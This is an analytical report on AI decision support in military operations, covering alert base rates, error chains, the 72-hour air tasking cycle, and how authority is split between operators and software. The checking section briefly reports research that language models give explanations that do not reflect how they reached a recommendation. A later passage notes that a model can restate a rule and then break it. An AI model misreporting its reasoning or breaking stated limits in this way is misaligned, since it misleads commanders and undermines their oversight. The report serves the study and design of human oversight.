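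Software fails to predict uprisings from social media. Posts may be plentiful, but there have been a few hundred uprisings at most, so the software has very few examples to learn from. The people who post may not resemble those who take part. An algorithm trained on one dialect of Arabic may misjudge a country that speaks another. More data would help with some of these problems, but no amount would remove all the uncertainty. Knowing that a fair coin lands heads half the time doesn't tell you how the next toss will land, and an enemy's next move is partly unpredictable in the same way.

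The wording of an output can make weak data look strong. Probasco and colleagues contrast a screen that shows a 90 percent chance of an uprising with one that shows that unrest occurred in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. The second wording prompts the operator to ask how many cases there were. If there were ten, she will treat the figure with some caution.

### Why most alerts can be false

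Data can also be unrepresentative because what the software is meant to detect was more common in the test than in the field. Suppose an air defence crew has 1,000 tracks, each a record of one moving object on radar, and 10 of them are hostile. The software raises an alert on 95 percent of the hostile tracks and, by mistake, on 5 percent of the others. On average, the results are as follows.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
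|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| No alert | 0.5 | 940.5 | 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 59 alerts, 9.5 are real, or about 16 percent. Roughly five alerts in six are false, even though a brochure could truthfully call the software 95 percent accurate. (Software that never raised an alert would be right about 99 percent of the tracks, which is a good reason to distrust accuracy as a measure of rare events.)

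Even if the software caught every hostile track, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to about 17 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent instead would raise it to about 66 percent. The share also depends on how common hostile tracks are where the crew is operating. With 100 hostile tracks among the 1,000, about 68 percent of the original software's alerts would be right. A tool that passed its trial in an exercise full of enemy aircraft could therefore produce mostly false alarms over a busy civilian air route.

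The detector is still very useful for deciding which tracks to examine, because it reduces 1,000 tracks to 59 and misses an average of only 0.5 hostile aircraft. But it is a very poor basis for deciding which tracks to shoot at. The same software can therefore warrant a high level of automation at one decision point and almost none at the next.

### Checking the answer and paying for mistakes

An operator's ability to check an AI tool's output depends on the deadline as much as on the software. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that balance flights and air traffic controllers' workloads up to seven days before the day of operation. Planners have ample time to review that advice, so the decision meets this criterion. An air defence decision would not meet it if the officer had 30 seconds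 to judge a recommendation built from a dozen sensors, even if that recommendation were better than the one the planners receive.

Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. Software might search thousands of routes for a convoy, and a transport planner could then confirm in a few minutes that every bridge on the chosen route can bear the trucks. But she would have to repeat the search to confirm that no faster route exists.

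To check the software's answer, an operator needs to compare it with a source outside the model, such as the original report, a map or a phone call. The software's explanation isn't enough. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models gave reasons that didn't reflect how they had reached their recommendations, and other research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice.

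GridOptions gives operators evidence for and against a range of options, whereas most tools offer one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of an electricity transmission operator. They say this design draws on operators' expertise and reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the tool. The idea is sensible, but their paper gives no measurements of its effect.

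Operators also need to know when the tool is failing or performing poorly. The US civil aviation standard, the FAA's *Automation* (2003), calls for an automated system to tell its user when either happens. AI decision support generally can't yet warn users when its answers are wrong, so a decision point shouldn't be judged suitable for AI on the assumption that a warning will appear.

The consequences of an error don't fit neatly under scope, data or interaction, but CSET covers them in its recommendations, which advise commanders to set criteria for using a system according to context and risk. Predicting which truck engines need maintenance is a suitable task for AI by this standard. If the software flags a healthy engine, a mechanic wastes an hour, and if it misses a worn one, the unit is no worse off than before, provided it keeps its routine inspections. If the unit cancels those inspections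 to save money, relying on the software becomes much riskier.

Launching a missile at an unidentified aircraft is a poor candidate for a high level of automation because nobody can undo it. The harm a mistake could do is a reason to limit what the software does at that decision point, but it may also be a reason to give the operator more information. For instance, showing the altitude trend to the captain of the Vincennes would have needed only a low level of automation for analysis and none for selecting a decision or acting.

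### Whether people and software make different mistakes

A person and a tool that are both right 90 percent of the time may do no better together than either would alone. Suppose an area holds 100 missile launchers, and an analyst and a classifier each miss 10. If they miss the same 10, using both finds no more launchers than using one. If they have only one miss in common, together they can find 99, as long as the analyst doesn't dismiss the launchers that only the classifier found. Their average scores are the same in both cases, so a buyer who compares only averages can't tell which case applies.

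A thermal camera with a classifier probably meets this criterion at night. It may detect a warm engine that the analyst can't see, while she may notice that the supposed launcher is parked at a bakery. Two checks don't meet the criterion if both depend on the same old map, as they did in the review of the Belgrade target. They also don't meet it if an inflatable decoy can fool both people and classifiers, and an enemy has good reason to build such decoys.

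A second sensor helps much more when its errors are independent of the software's. Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates examined the 59 alerts from the air defence example. If its errors were independent, about 78 percent of the alerts it confirmed would be real, although the crew would miss about half a hostile track more on average. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the software, the share of real alerts would stay at 16 percent.

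To measure the overlap, the team needs a set of cases with known answers, and the analyst has to record her judgement before she sees the software's. Otherwise, agreement may only mean that she copied the software's. This is the most direct way to answer CSET's question about the capabilities of the person and the machine as a single system.

### Errors along a chain

Errors can build up when decision steps are linked, as they could with the three tools that MASH joined. Suppose five steps must all be right, each is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All five will then be right about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). For all five to be right 95 percent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99 percent of the time.

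Errors in a real headquarters are rarely independent. If five steps are each right 95 percent of the time and all fail on the same occasions, such as nights with poor communications, the whole chain is also right 95 percent of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same occasion, the chain is right only 75 percent of the time. The true figure lies between these two.

The calculation is most useful for deciding where to spend effort. Suppose four steps are right 95 percent of the time and a fifth is right only 70 percent of the time. The chain then succeeds about 57 percent of the time. Making one of the good steps perfect would raise this to 60 percent, while bringing the weak step up to 95 percent would raise it to 77 percent. Vendors tend to demonstrate software on the steps where it works well, which may not be the steps where the staff needs help.

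The resupply register gives a small example of how to combine the criteria with the four functions. The judgements in this example are about a plausible unit, and a real unit should test them.

| Decision point | How it fares | Support that seems reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Is this stock count good enough to act on? | Does well on all five: the question is narrow, past reports exist, a call checks the answer, a false warning costs only that call, and software doesn't tire | Flag suspicious counts automatically |
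| Which road should the convoy use? | Bounded and mostly checkable, but the data may omit last night's damage | Suggest several routes and show the age of each road report |
| Which battery goes short? | Few comparable past cases, priorities that change daily and costly errors | Show the likely effect of each choice, with no ranking |

The software in the first row is the least impressive but probably the best purchase, because it supports a weak step and a wrong flag wastes only a few minutes.

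### Language models in plans and crises

These criteria are hardest to apply to language models because the models can produce plausible output at nearly every decision point. The US Air Force's DASH experiments tested companies' tools in a simulated battle, so they were not a general test of language models as military planners.

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose software that would support the whole planning process, from studying the terrain to choosing a plan. They acknowledge that public evaluations of such complete systems remain limited because armed forces and companies keep the details secret. Their paper presents only a design, which can't establish how often the system's plans would work.

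Park and colleagues also describe recent simulations in which advanced language models play the leaders of opposing countries in a military crisis, respond to each other's moves and weigh the risk of escalation. In scenarios based on the conflict between Iran and Israel, Claude, GPT and Gemini proposed and compared ways to attack and respond over repeated rounds. Park and colleagues conclude that such models can now reason strategically in complex conflicts. Their evidence is a description of what the models did, with no scores, number of runs or comparison with human players.

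Taking part in a simulation is not enough to justify using a model's advice in a real crisis. It shows that the model can produce relevant moves, but a commander needs to know whether they are better than the moves her staff would have made. Most crises have no known correct answer to check those moves against. When the simulated opponent is another language model, a strategy may succeed because both models learned from similar writing about how leaders behave, which a real opponent may not have read.

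Crisis advice also fits the criteria poorly. The task has no clear boundary, there are few comparable past cases, and some mistakes can't be undone. A model could still help with bounded parts of the work, such as finding every earlier statement by a foreign ministry about a disputed island and linking to each one so an analyst can read it.

A more informative test would give two groups of officers the same 20 planning problems and let only one group use the model. Experienced planners would mark the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Some problems should appear twice, with one fact changed the second time, such as a closed bridge, to see whether the plan changes when it should. The testers should also ask the model each question several times. If it recommends a strike in six runs out of ten and waiting in the other four, a commander who asks once will see only one of these answers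 and may never learn about the other.

Military use of AI has begun before such tests have been done. Park and colleagues cite reports that the US military has connected Claude to Maven, where it helps analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. Prioritising targets involves selection as well as analysis, so it needs stronger evidence than summarising does.

### What the software can't count

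Even a tool that meets every criterion might push commanders towards positional warfare, in which an army holds favourable ground and wears the attacker down. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), Peter Layton argues that AI support favours quantitative measures. Software can count destroyed vehicles and remaining shells, but it has much more trouble assessing surprise or whether an enemy commander is about to lose his nerve. Teams that rely on it may therefore drift away from manoeuvre warfare, which aims to make the enemy's will collapse.

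His evidence is thin, as he partly concedes. He suggests that Ukraine's growing use of its Delta system in 2023 contributed to the shift to positional fighting, but calls the idea "conceivable, but unprovable". Minefields and drones would explain much of that shift. Israel's use of the Lavender targeting system in Gaza gives him better evidence for a narrower claim. By his account, ordinary fighters came to dominate the list of targets because they were easier to find quickly than senior commanders, although they mattered less. Israeli commanders chose to use the list that way, but software that finds one kind of target faster makes that choice more tempting.

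Armies also counted the wrong things long before AI. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by enemy body counts, which staff officers tallied. A headquarters without the software would not necessarily give more weight to morale or politics.

Layton proposes deliberately deciding how much weight to give the person and the software, according to the purpose of the decision. One way is to list, for each decision point, the important factors missing from the data, and have the decision-maker consider them before seeing any ranking. Suppose one battery is 300 shells short and another is 200 short. The software would send the trucks to the first. But the commander may know that the second is covering the withdrawal of an allied battalion whose government is considering whether to stay in the war.

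## A worked example: the 72-hour air tasking cycle

The joint air tasking cycle is the process US forces use to plan air strikes. Over 72 hours, staff turn a commander's guidance into an air tasking order, which sets out the missions aircraft will fly in a 24-hour period. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco chose it as their second case study, alongside ammunition resupply, and judged what AI could do at each planning stage.

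The cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets. For each one, planners need a suitable weapon, an aircraft and a crew, and often tankers, escorts and jamming aircraft as well. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two researchers saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. A faster process handles unexpected targets, but it relies on a few aircraft kept on alert.

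### From guidance to takeoff

The joint doctrine on targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the cycle into six stages. The hours below count down to the start of the flying day. Stage 3 has two parts that overlap in practice. One is weaponeering, or working out which weapons, and how many, would do the desired damage.

| Stage | Hours before flying | What people decide | Product | AI support that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose |
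|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guidance | 72 to 60 | What the day's air operations should achieve | Air operations directive | Outside their study |
| 2. Target development | 60 to 36 | Which targets to attack, and in what order of priority | Prioritised target list | Strong: manage the list in one system |
| 3A. Weaponeering | 48 to 18, with 3B | Which weapons to use, and which units could deliver them | Inputs to the air battle plan | Limited: gather information for planners |
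| 3B. Allocation | 48 to 18, with 3A | Which aircraft, crews and tankers go where, and when | Master air attack plan, due at 24 hours | Strong: generate the schedule |
| 4. Order production | 18 to 12 | Refuelling times, call signs, radio frequencies and airspace | Air tasking order and two supporting documents | Strong: write the documents |
| 5. Execution | 0 to 24 hours after the start | Whether to redirect aircraft | The flights themselves | Outside their study |
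| 6. Assessment | During and after the flights | Whether the attack worked or needs repeating | Damage assessment | Outside their study |

Suppose the directive gives priority to cutting enemy communications, and an analyst nominates a telephone exchange. The joint force commander approves a target list that includes the exchange. A planner then needs to know whether the aim is to close the exchange for a week or destroy the equipment inside, because these may need different weapons. Another planner assigns two fighters and a tanker. The air commander approves the overall plan, and staff add the call signs and frequencies. On the night of the mission, the air commander may send the fighters after a missile launcher instead. Afterwards, analysts assess whether the exchange still works, and their assessment affects the next target list.

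The U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle* describes the process as iterative and says staff sometimes carry out stages in parallel. According to *JP 3-60*, at least five orders are usually in progress at once. While pilots fly today's order, staff assess yesterday's, write tomorrow's and plan the two after that.

### Where software would do most of the work

Staff have mostly built the target list in Excel and PowerPoint, with separate copies at different commands. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would replace these files with one system that holds the list, the imagery and the intelligence behind each target. They expect staff savings like those claimed for the 18th Airborne Corps, but the evidence for those claims is weak.

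They consider allocation ideal for software because, as with ammunition delivery, parcel companies already solve a similar problem. The task is bounded, and a planner can check whether a tanker has enough fuel for the aircraft it is due to meet, but she will find it harder to check whether the schedule puts the right targets first. Suppose four aircraft could hit either the target ranked 10th or the two ranked 20th and 21st. The target list ranks the targets by priority, but it doesn't show whether the 10th is worth more than the other two together. Scheduling software needs a rule for this, and the commander should know what it is.

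Order production is the easiest case. The air tasking order has a rigid format, and filling it in by hand is slow and error-prone. The Air Force's existing planning system already generates the documents, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think such tools will probably be good enough for the most rigid documents. They see a role for language models in the special instructions, which people read, and in preparing versions for allies with restricted details removed. The allied versions need careful checking because the text may read well even when a safety instruction is missing, which is harder for a program to detect than two missions on one radio frequency.

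The Air Force has been modernising parts of this work for years. Its newer planning suite, KRADOS, first went into use at an operations centre in 2021. Of the newer tools that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found, KRADOS seems to be the only one that operations centres have connected to live data, and none appears to manage the whole cycle.

### Choosing weapons and matching them to targets

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI could do weaponeering reliably and say the work still requires experienced people. The Air Force has tested software that matches weapons to targets ("match effectors"), and officials reported that it made about as many errors as people did. The two judgements are mostly about different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to.

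A matching tool needs data on what each aircraft, ship or missile battery can deliver, and some of that data must come from weaponeering. For the telephone exchange, a planner must estimate how many bombs of what type would wreck the equipment without bringing down the flats next door. If her estimate is wrong, the tool can still find the fastest aircraft, but that aircraft may deliver a bomb unsuited to the target.

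The tasks do overlap, because stage 3A also includes matching the chosen weapons to units that can carry them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are more cautious here than the Air Force. They would have software show planners what is available, while the Air Force's tools also rank the options. There is little evidence for either approach, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite no test of AI weaponeering and the Air Force's results come from short simulations. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists "matching" among the targeting tasks that tools in the Maven Smart System help with or perform, but the fact that a tool is in use doesn't show that it is reliable.

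Past strikes could provide a better test. Under *JP 3-60*, assessors compare a weapon's actual effect with the effect planners predicted. Researchers could give software the same targets and weapons without the results and see whether it predicts them better than the planners did. This would test its predictions but not all of its recommendations, since nobody knows what a different bomb would have done to the same building.

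### Nine hours out of 72

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI would speed up steps that take 60 of the cycle's 72 hours. Stages 2, 3 and 4 last 24, 30 and 6 hours, which adds up to 60. But stage 3 starts 12 hours before stage 2 ends, so the three stages take 48 hours from start to finish.

They estimate that allocation could fall from 12–18 hours to "a few hours". The table shows how this would affect the whole cycle if "a few" means three and nothing else changes. The last row adds an invented time saving in order production.

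| Change | Most the cycle could shrink | New length |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation falls from 12 hours to 3 | 9 hours | 63 hours |
| Allocation falls from 18 hours to 3 | 15 hours | 57 hours |
| Allocation falls from 12 hours to 3, and order production from 6 to 1 | 14 hours | 58 hours |

These are limits because a faster step shortens the cycle only if it is on the critical path, the longest run of steps in which each must wait for the one before. For example, the attack planners prepare for 12 hours while they wait for the approved target list. Halving that preparation time would not shorten the cycle, because the list would arrive at the same time.

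The current figure for allocation comes from *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*, a 2005 thesis by three Air Force officers, Conner, Lambertson and Roberson. It schedules 12 hours for attack planning, made up of two opening meetings, nine hours of detailed work and a briefing for the air commander's approval. If software did the detailed work instantly, the meetings and briefing would still take three hours. Cutting attack planning from 12 hours to three is therefore close to the best possible result unless the meetings also get shorter, and it would leave no time to revise the software's plan.

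All these numbers are uncertain. Conner and colleagues call their times notional, and nobody has built the system that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, so its time savings are estimates.

Some time could be saved without AI. Conner and colleagues counted eight steps in producing the target list, including three largely redundant review meetings that they wanted to merge into one. In their schedule, the three meetings and their preparation take five hours. One meeting with an hour's preparation would take two hours in total, saving three.

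Time saved at one step can also be lost at the next. Conner and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players roll dice and pass matchsticks down a line. A player who rolls a six but has only two matchsticks can pass on only two, so good rolls don't make up for bad ones and the line falls behind. Similarly, an attack plan that is ready nine hours early helps only if the people who write the order are ready for it.

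A shorter cycle would still produce one order a day, but the target list could close 27 hours before flying instead of 36, as it does now. A target that became urgent 30 hours ahead could then go into that day's order rather than the next one.

Faster allocation might be more useful after the list has closed. Adding a target late means taking aircraft from another mission, which changes the tanker plan and so affects other aircraft. People can rarely work through these changes in time. Software that could do so in minutes would be useful even if the cycle stayed at 72 hours.

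It would also help where staff are most stretched. Conner and colleagues modelled a war with 600 flights a day and five overlapping orders. At the busiest times, the attack planning and order production teams needed twice as many people as they had. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco most want to automate the work of these teams. The thesis is two decades old, but its model supports that choice better than it supports the idea that automation would greatly shorten the 72-hour cycle.

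### Data in spreadsheets and slides

As with ammunition, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see getting data out of units' own files as the main obstacle. In their example, a target needs four cruise missiles, and a squadron has two available pilots and two aircraft that can carry two missiles each. That looks sufficient, but the pilots also need a specific qualification to use the missile. Unless the software has their records, someone has to call the squadron to check.

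Out-of-date records could be worse than missing ones, because the software would assign the pilots without anyone calling the squadron. If 2 percent of the flights in a 600-flight plan relied on an out-of-date record of an aircraft or crew, 12 flights would have a problem that the squadron could have spotted.

Units withhold data mainly for bureaucratic reasons, some of which are sensible. They worry that outsiders will misread their figures or find mistakes in them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think these units should share their data and help decide how the software uses it.

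They also say that senior support for data sharing has never been stronger, citing a January 2026 order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. But a Pentagon review called for common data standards in 2006, and further directives followed. Over those two decades the military got much better at sharing intelligence and the locations of its forces, but made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, truck drivers and pilots' qualifications. Another order may not be enough, because squadrons have to do the work of keeping their records current while most of the benefit goes to planners elsewhere.

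### An outdated no-strike list

The no-strike list contains places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals and embassies. Suppose an analyst learns on Monday that a clinic has moved into a warehouse on the target list, and moves the warehouse to the no-strike list. Another headquarters, on a separate classified network, still has Sunday's spreadsheet and keeps planning the attack. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that such version errors can kill civilians or even friendly troops. Shared drives were supposed to prevent these errors, but secrecy rules and poor communications often force staff to edit separate copies.

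A single system would remove many of these errors, though copies would remain wherever networks can't connect. If nobody had recorded the clinic's move, the system would also give everyone the same wrong entry, as happened with the Chinese embassy's old address in Belgrade. AI might help find the clinic, but somebody would still have to add that finding to every copy of the list. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that can search reports and other unstructured data for signs of civilians near a target.

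The timetable adds to the danger because nearly 60 hours can pass between theQclosing of the target list and the last attack. The list closes 36 hours before flying begins, and the last aircraft may attack almost 24 hours after flying begins. Staff should therefore check the targets against the current no-strike list when the order goes out and again shortly before each attack. A simple program can do this, provided it has the latest list and shows the list's date.

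### Where the saved hours go

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope that staff who no longer have to build schedules will spend more time reviewing them. They also warn that leaders impressed by fast software may underestimate the time and people needed for the remaining judgements.

If allocation takes nine hours less and ten people spend that time reviewing 300 targets, each target gets 18 minutes of extra attention. If the commander also doubles the number of targets, each gets nine minutes. If she instead uses the nine hours to keep the target list open longer, the targets get no extra review. Any of these could be the right choice in a particular war, but commanders will feel more pressure to save time than to add review, because they notice when a target has to wait three days but may never hear about a mistake that a reviewer would have caught. A commander who wants the extra review should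 give it a fixed place in the timetable, as the approval briefing has now.

Cutting staff is harder to undo. In Conner and colleagues' schedule, 20 people spend nine hours on detailed attack planning, or 180 person-hours. If software allowed a headquarters to keep only five of them and then failed, those five would need 36 hours to do the work by hand, which is all the time between the closing of the target list and the first takeoff.

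## How authority is divided between the operator and the system

Authority is the recognised right to take, approve, stop or delegate a decision. Software that can build an attack plan in minutes could also send it to the squadrons, but that ability doesn't give it the authority to do so. A headquarters has to decide what authority the software has at each decision point.

### Ability, authority, responsibility and accountability

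People may mean any of four things when they call someone "responsible" for a decision. The supply officer who must choose a depot for the battery can illustrate all four.

| Term | Meaning | In the ammunition example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Having the skill, information and time to settle the question well | She can see the stock at both depots and has an hour to choose |
| Authority | The recognised right to take, approve, stop or delegate the decision | Brigade rules let her draw on either depot |
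| Responsibility | The duty to see that the job gets done properly | She must get shells to the battery before noon |
| Accountability | Having to explain the result afterwards and accept the consequences | If the guns fall silent, the brigade commander will ask her why |

A routing program may be better than the operator at finding the right depot but still have no authority to send a truck. A commander can give it that authority within limits but remains responsible for doing so, and nobody can discipline a program. In a 2024 UK government concept note, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle acknowledge that it is unclear who takes responsibility for the results of an AI model's errors.

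The four can be divided between people and software in a single strike. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a target that is about to move. An analyst asks the software for options that use only the forces already in place. The software offers one with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of the harm to civilians. The authorising commander and a military lawyer then weigh that harm against the risk of losing the target.

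Suppose the software estimates that a strike will kill two people, the commander approves it, and 14 people die. The software had used a population map that left out a refugee camp set up the month before. An office in another country chose the map, the screen didn't show its date, and the commander had no right to order a newer one. She had the authority to approve the strike and is accountable for it, but she had no influence over the error in the estimate.

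Punishing her would leave the map unchanged, and the next commander would see the same kind of estimate. Her colleagues might start refusing every option to protect themselves. The office that chose the map may never hear about the strike. A better arrangement would show her the map's date, let her demand a fresh estimate, and make a named person in that office responsible for keeping the map current. If she then ignored an old date, she would deserve much more of the blame.

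Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, discuss "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Its usual conditions include predictable technology, accurate information, time for a person to judge and intervene, and someone who is accountable. An armed force can meet the last condition by naming someone in an order. The others take money and testing, so there is some risk that it will meet only that one.

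### Five ways to divide one decision

The ten-level scale of automation is too detailed for most staff work. Five arrangements cover most of that work, and the table applies them to the choice of depot, which has a 06:00 deadline. The entries on settings and on returning control are suggestions for a plausible unit.

| Arrangement | What the software does | If nobody answers by 06:00 | Who may change the settings | How control returns to the person |
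|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows stock and road reports | No trucks leave | The supply officer | She never gave it up |
| Recommends | Ranks the north depot first | No trucks leave | The brigade commander sets the ranking rule; the supply officer may re-sort the list | She chooses another depot |
| Acts on consent | Drafts the order and sends it once she approves | The draft waits and no trucks leave | The commander decides who may approve | She rejects the draft and writes her own |
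| Acts unless vetoed | Sends the order at 06:00 unless she objects | The trucks leave | Only the commander may turn this on or change the time allowed | She objects before 06:00, or recalls the trucks before they cross the river |
| Acts and reports | Sends the order at once and tells her | The trucks have already left | Only the commander, who also limits the depots and quantities | She switches it off and receives a list of orders under way |

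The default when time runs out deserves the most thought. If the supply officer is asleep, the first three arrangements leave the battery without shells at noon, and the last two may send trucks towards a collapsed bridge. Doing nothing is usually the safer default for an irreversible choice such as a missile launch, but a ship under real attack may be hit while its crew waits for an answer. Patriot has an automatic mode for attacks that leave people too little time to respond. Somebody therefore has to compare the harm from a wrong action with the harm from a late one, and record the chosen default.

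Overload also has different effects under consent and veto rules. Suppose 20 draft orders arrive together, each with a ten-minute limit, and the supply officer needs 72 seconds to check one. She can check only eight in time. If the software needs her consent, the other 12 orders are late. If it acts unless she objects, those 12 go out unread and are logged as orders she did not object to.

A small change to a setting can move a decision from one row of the table to another. If an engineer cuts the operator's time to object from ten minutes to ten seconds, the software in effect acts and reports, even if the manual describes it differently. The log should therefore record who changed the time limit and its previous value.

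Madison and colleagues describe two briefings that let US Army commanders check what they are delegating before a mission. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission. Before letting software send orders, an operator could similarly have it list the limits it will apply and then give it a test case, such as a closed bridge. The test case matters more than the list because a language model can restate a rule correctly and then break it.

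An operator needs time to take back control. If a supply officer takes 40 seconds to understand the situation and 30 to send an order, the software must return the decision to her at least 70 seconds before the deadline and show her the orders it has sent and the reports it relied on. If it returns the decision with only 20 seconds left, she becomes responsible for an outcome she can no longer affect.

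### Two meanings of "human on the loop"

Officials tend to say that a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop", and rarely describe a system by its default. "On the loop" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

Colonel Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the DASH experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a human in the loop helps work out the decision. When the human is on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations and puts them in order, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". His "on the loop" corresponds to software that recommends or acts on consent in the table above.

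In weapons policy, a human on the loop supervises a weapon that can select and attack targets without further instructions, and the weapon acts unless the human steps in to stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on lethal autonomous weapons uses the phrase in this sense.

| | Ohlund's usage | Weapons policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the person on the loop does | Chooses from options the software has ranked | Watches the weapon and stops it if necessary |
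| What happens if the person does nothing | No action follows | The weapon may attack |
| What a test should measure | Whether people can tell good options from bad ones | Whether people notice a problem in time, and whether the weapon stops |

Saying that battle managers are moving from "in" to "on" the loop doesn't make clear whether they keep the final say. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the unit that hosts the Air Force's experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always be the final decision-maker.

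NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, covers a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April and has not published. The revised doctrine describes current practice as "in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor, and adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

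A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But the official didn't specify which decisions are critical. A sentence such as "if the operator does nothing for 30 seconds, the software sends no order" would be more useful than either phrase about loops.

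### Fixed and adjustable divisions

A commander can fix the division of authority in advance, or let either the operator or the software change it during the work. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, propose a largely fixed division for the Brazilian armed forces. The software would have the most freedom in administrative work, where it could query and combine logistics or financial data by itself. In operational work, it could propose courses of action for the commander to approve. In tactical work, it could only issue alerts and suggestions, and people would keep direct control of anything that affects a weapon.

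The main advantage of a fixed division is that everyone can learn it before combat. But the categories are broad in Braga and colleagues' proposal. Logistics data counts as administrative, yet an outdated stock count can leave an artillery battery without shells during a battle. Setting permissions for each decision point would be safer. Nobody has tested Braga and colleagues' design. The Air Force's experiments offer better evidence that a fixed division can work, since crews who kept the final decision still worked several times faster with the software. The published results don't compare that division with any other, so they don't show that it is the best.

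If the operator can adjust the division of authority, she can act on things she knows and the software doesn't. She might let it send routine orders on a quiet night, then require it to get her consent once she hears that the enemy is bombing the roads. But she has to notice that a change is needed and make it, probably when she is busiest. The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. Maven lets users build their own workflows, and its growth suggests that people like some control over their tools, but it doesn't show that they choose the right level of automation under pressure.

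Software that changes the division of authority on its own could help an operator who is too busy to request a change. For example, it might start sending routine orders when 15 drafts are waiting, but she may then lose track of which orders still need her approval. Madison and colleagues argue that when a system changes its behaviour through learning, people find it harder to keep an accurate idea of what it will do. They are writing about AI in general and don't measure the effect, but the concern seems stronger when the system changes who decides. An enemy could also exploit such software by sending enough decoys to overload the crew, so that it takes over just when its data is worst.

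Walker and Smeddle place decisions on a scale from human-only to fully autonomous, based on factors including time, information, risk, trust and the law. The time and information available can change within minutes during an operation, while the law usually doesn't. This suggests a mixed arrangement, in which the commander decides what the software may never do without consent and the operator adjusts the rest. The software could suggest taking on more work, but a person would have to agree.

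An experiment could check whether this is better than a fixed division. The same crews would run comparable scenarios under each arrangement, in varying order. The measures of oversight that Braga and colleagues propose, how long approval takes and how often people override the software, would show part of the result. Researchers should also stop the scenario at random moments and ask each operator what the software will do next if she does nothing. A wrong answer would show that she has lost track of the division, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

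### The rules in December 2026

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

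Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, generates targets or ranks courses of action. Its purpose clause supports this reading, since a target list is not a weapon system. The boundary is less clear when Maven passes a target's details directly to the Army's artillery control software. Commanders must still ensure that a strike that begins with a target list complies with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but the directive does not specifically require anyone to test and review the software that made the list.

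CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This makes sense for software that can order a strike by itself. But if the definition covered everything that feeds into targeting, it would also include a database of embassy addresses. Errors in such a database can get people killed, as the Belgrade bombing showed, but a weapons review would be a poor way to keep it up to date.

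In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued one, so the 2023 text remains the one to use. According to Small Wars Journal, the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and the Pentagon could do that without mentioning decision support. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable "at every level of command", but that passage concerns Americans' privacy and civil liberties, so it doesn't settle who is accountable for a bad choice of target.

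Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 deals more with what AI models can do than with who has authority. It provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing the models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before the framework is ready, because forces are already using the software. Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum on AI is mainly about adopting it faster. It also calls for contracts to permit "any lawful use", which makes it harder for vendors to forbid particular uses but doesn't divide authority between the operator and the system.

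In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft for fiscal 2027 with more detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft would require systems to let people supervise, intervene and return to manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses. It would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon but not from nuclear targeting, so even for nuclear weapons the rule on decision support would be looser than the rule on the decision itself.

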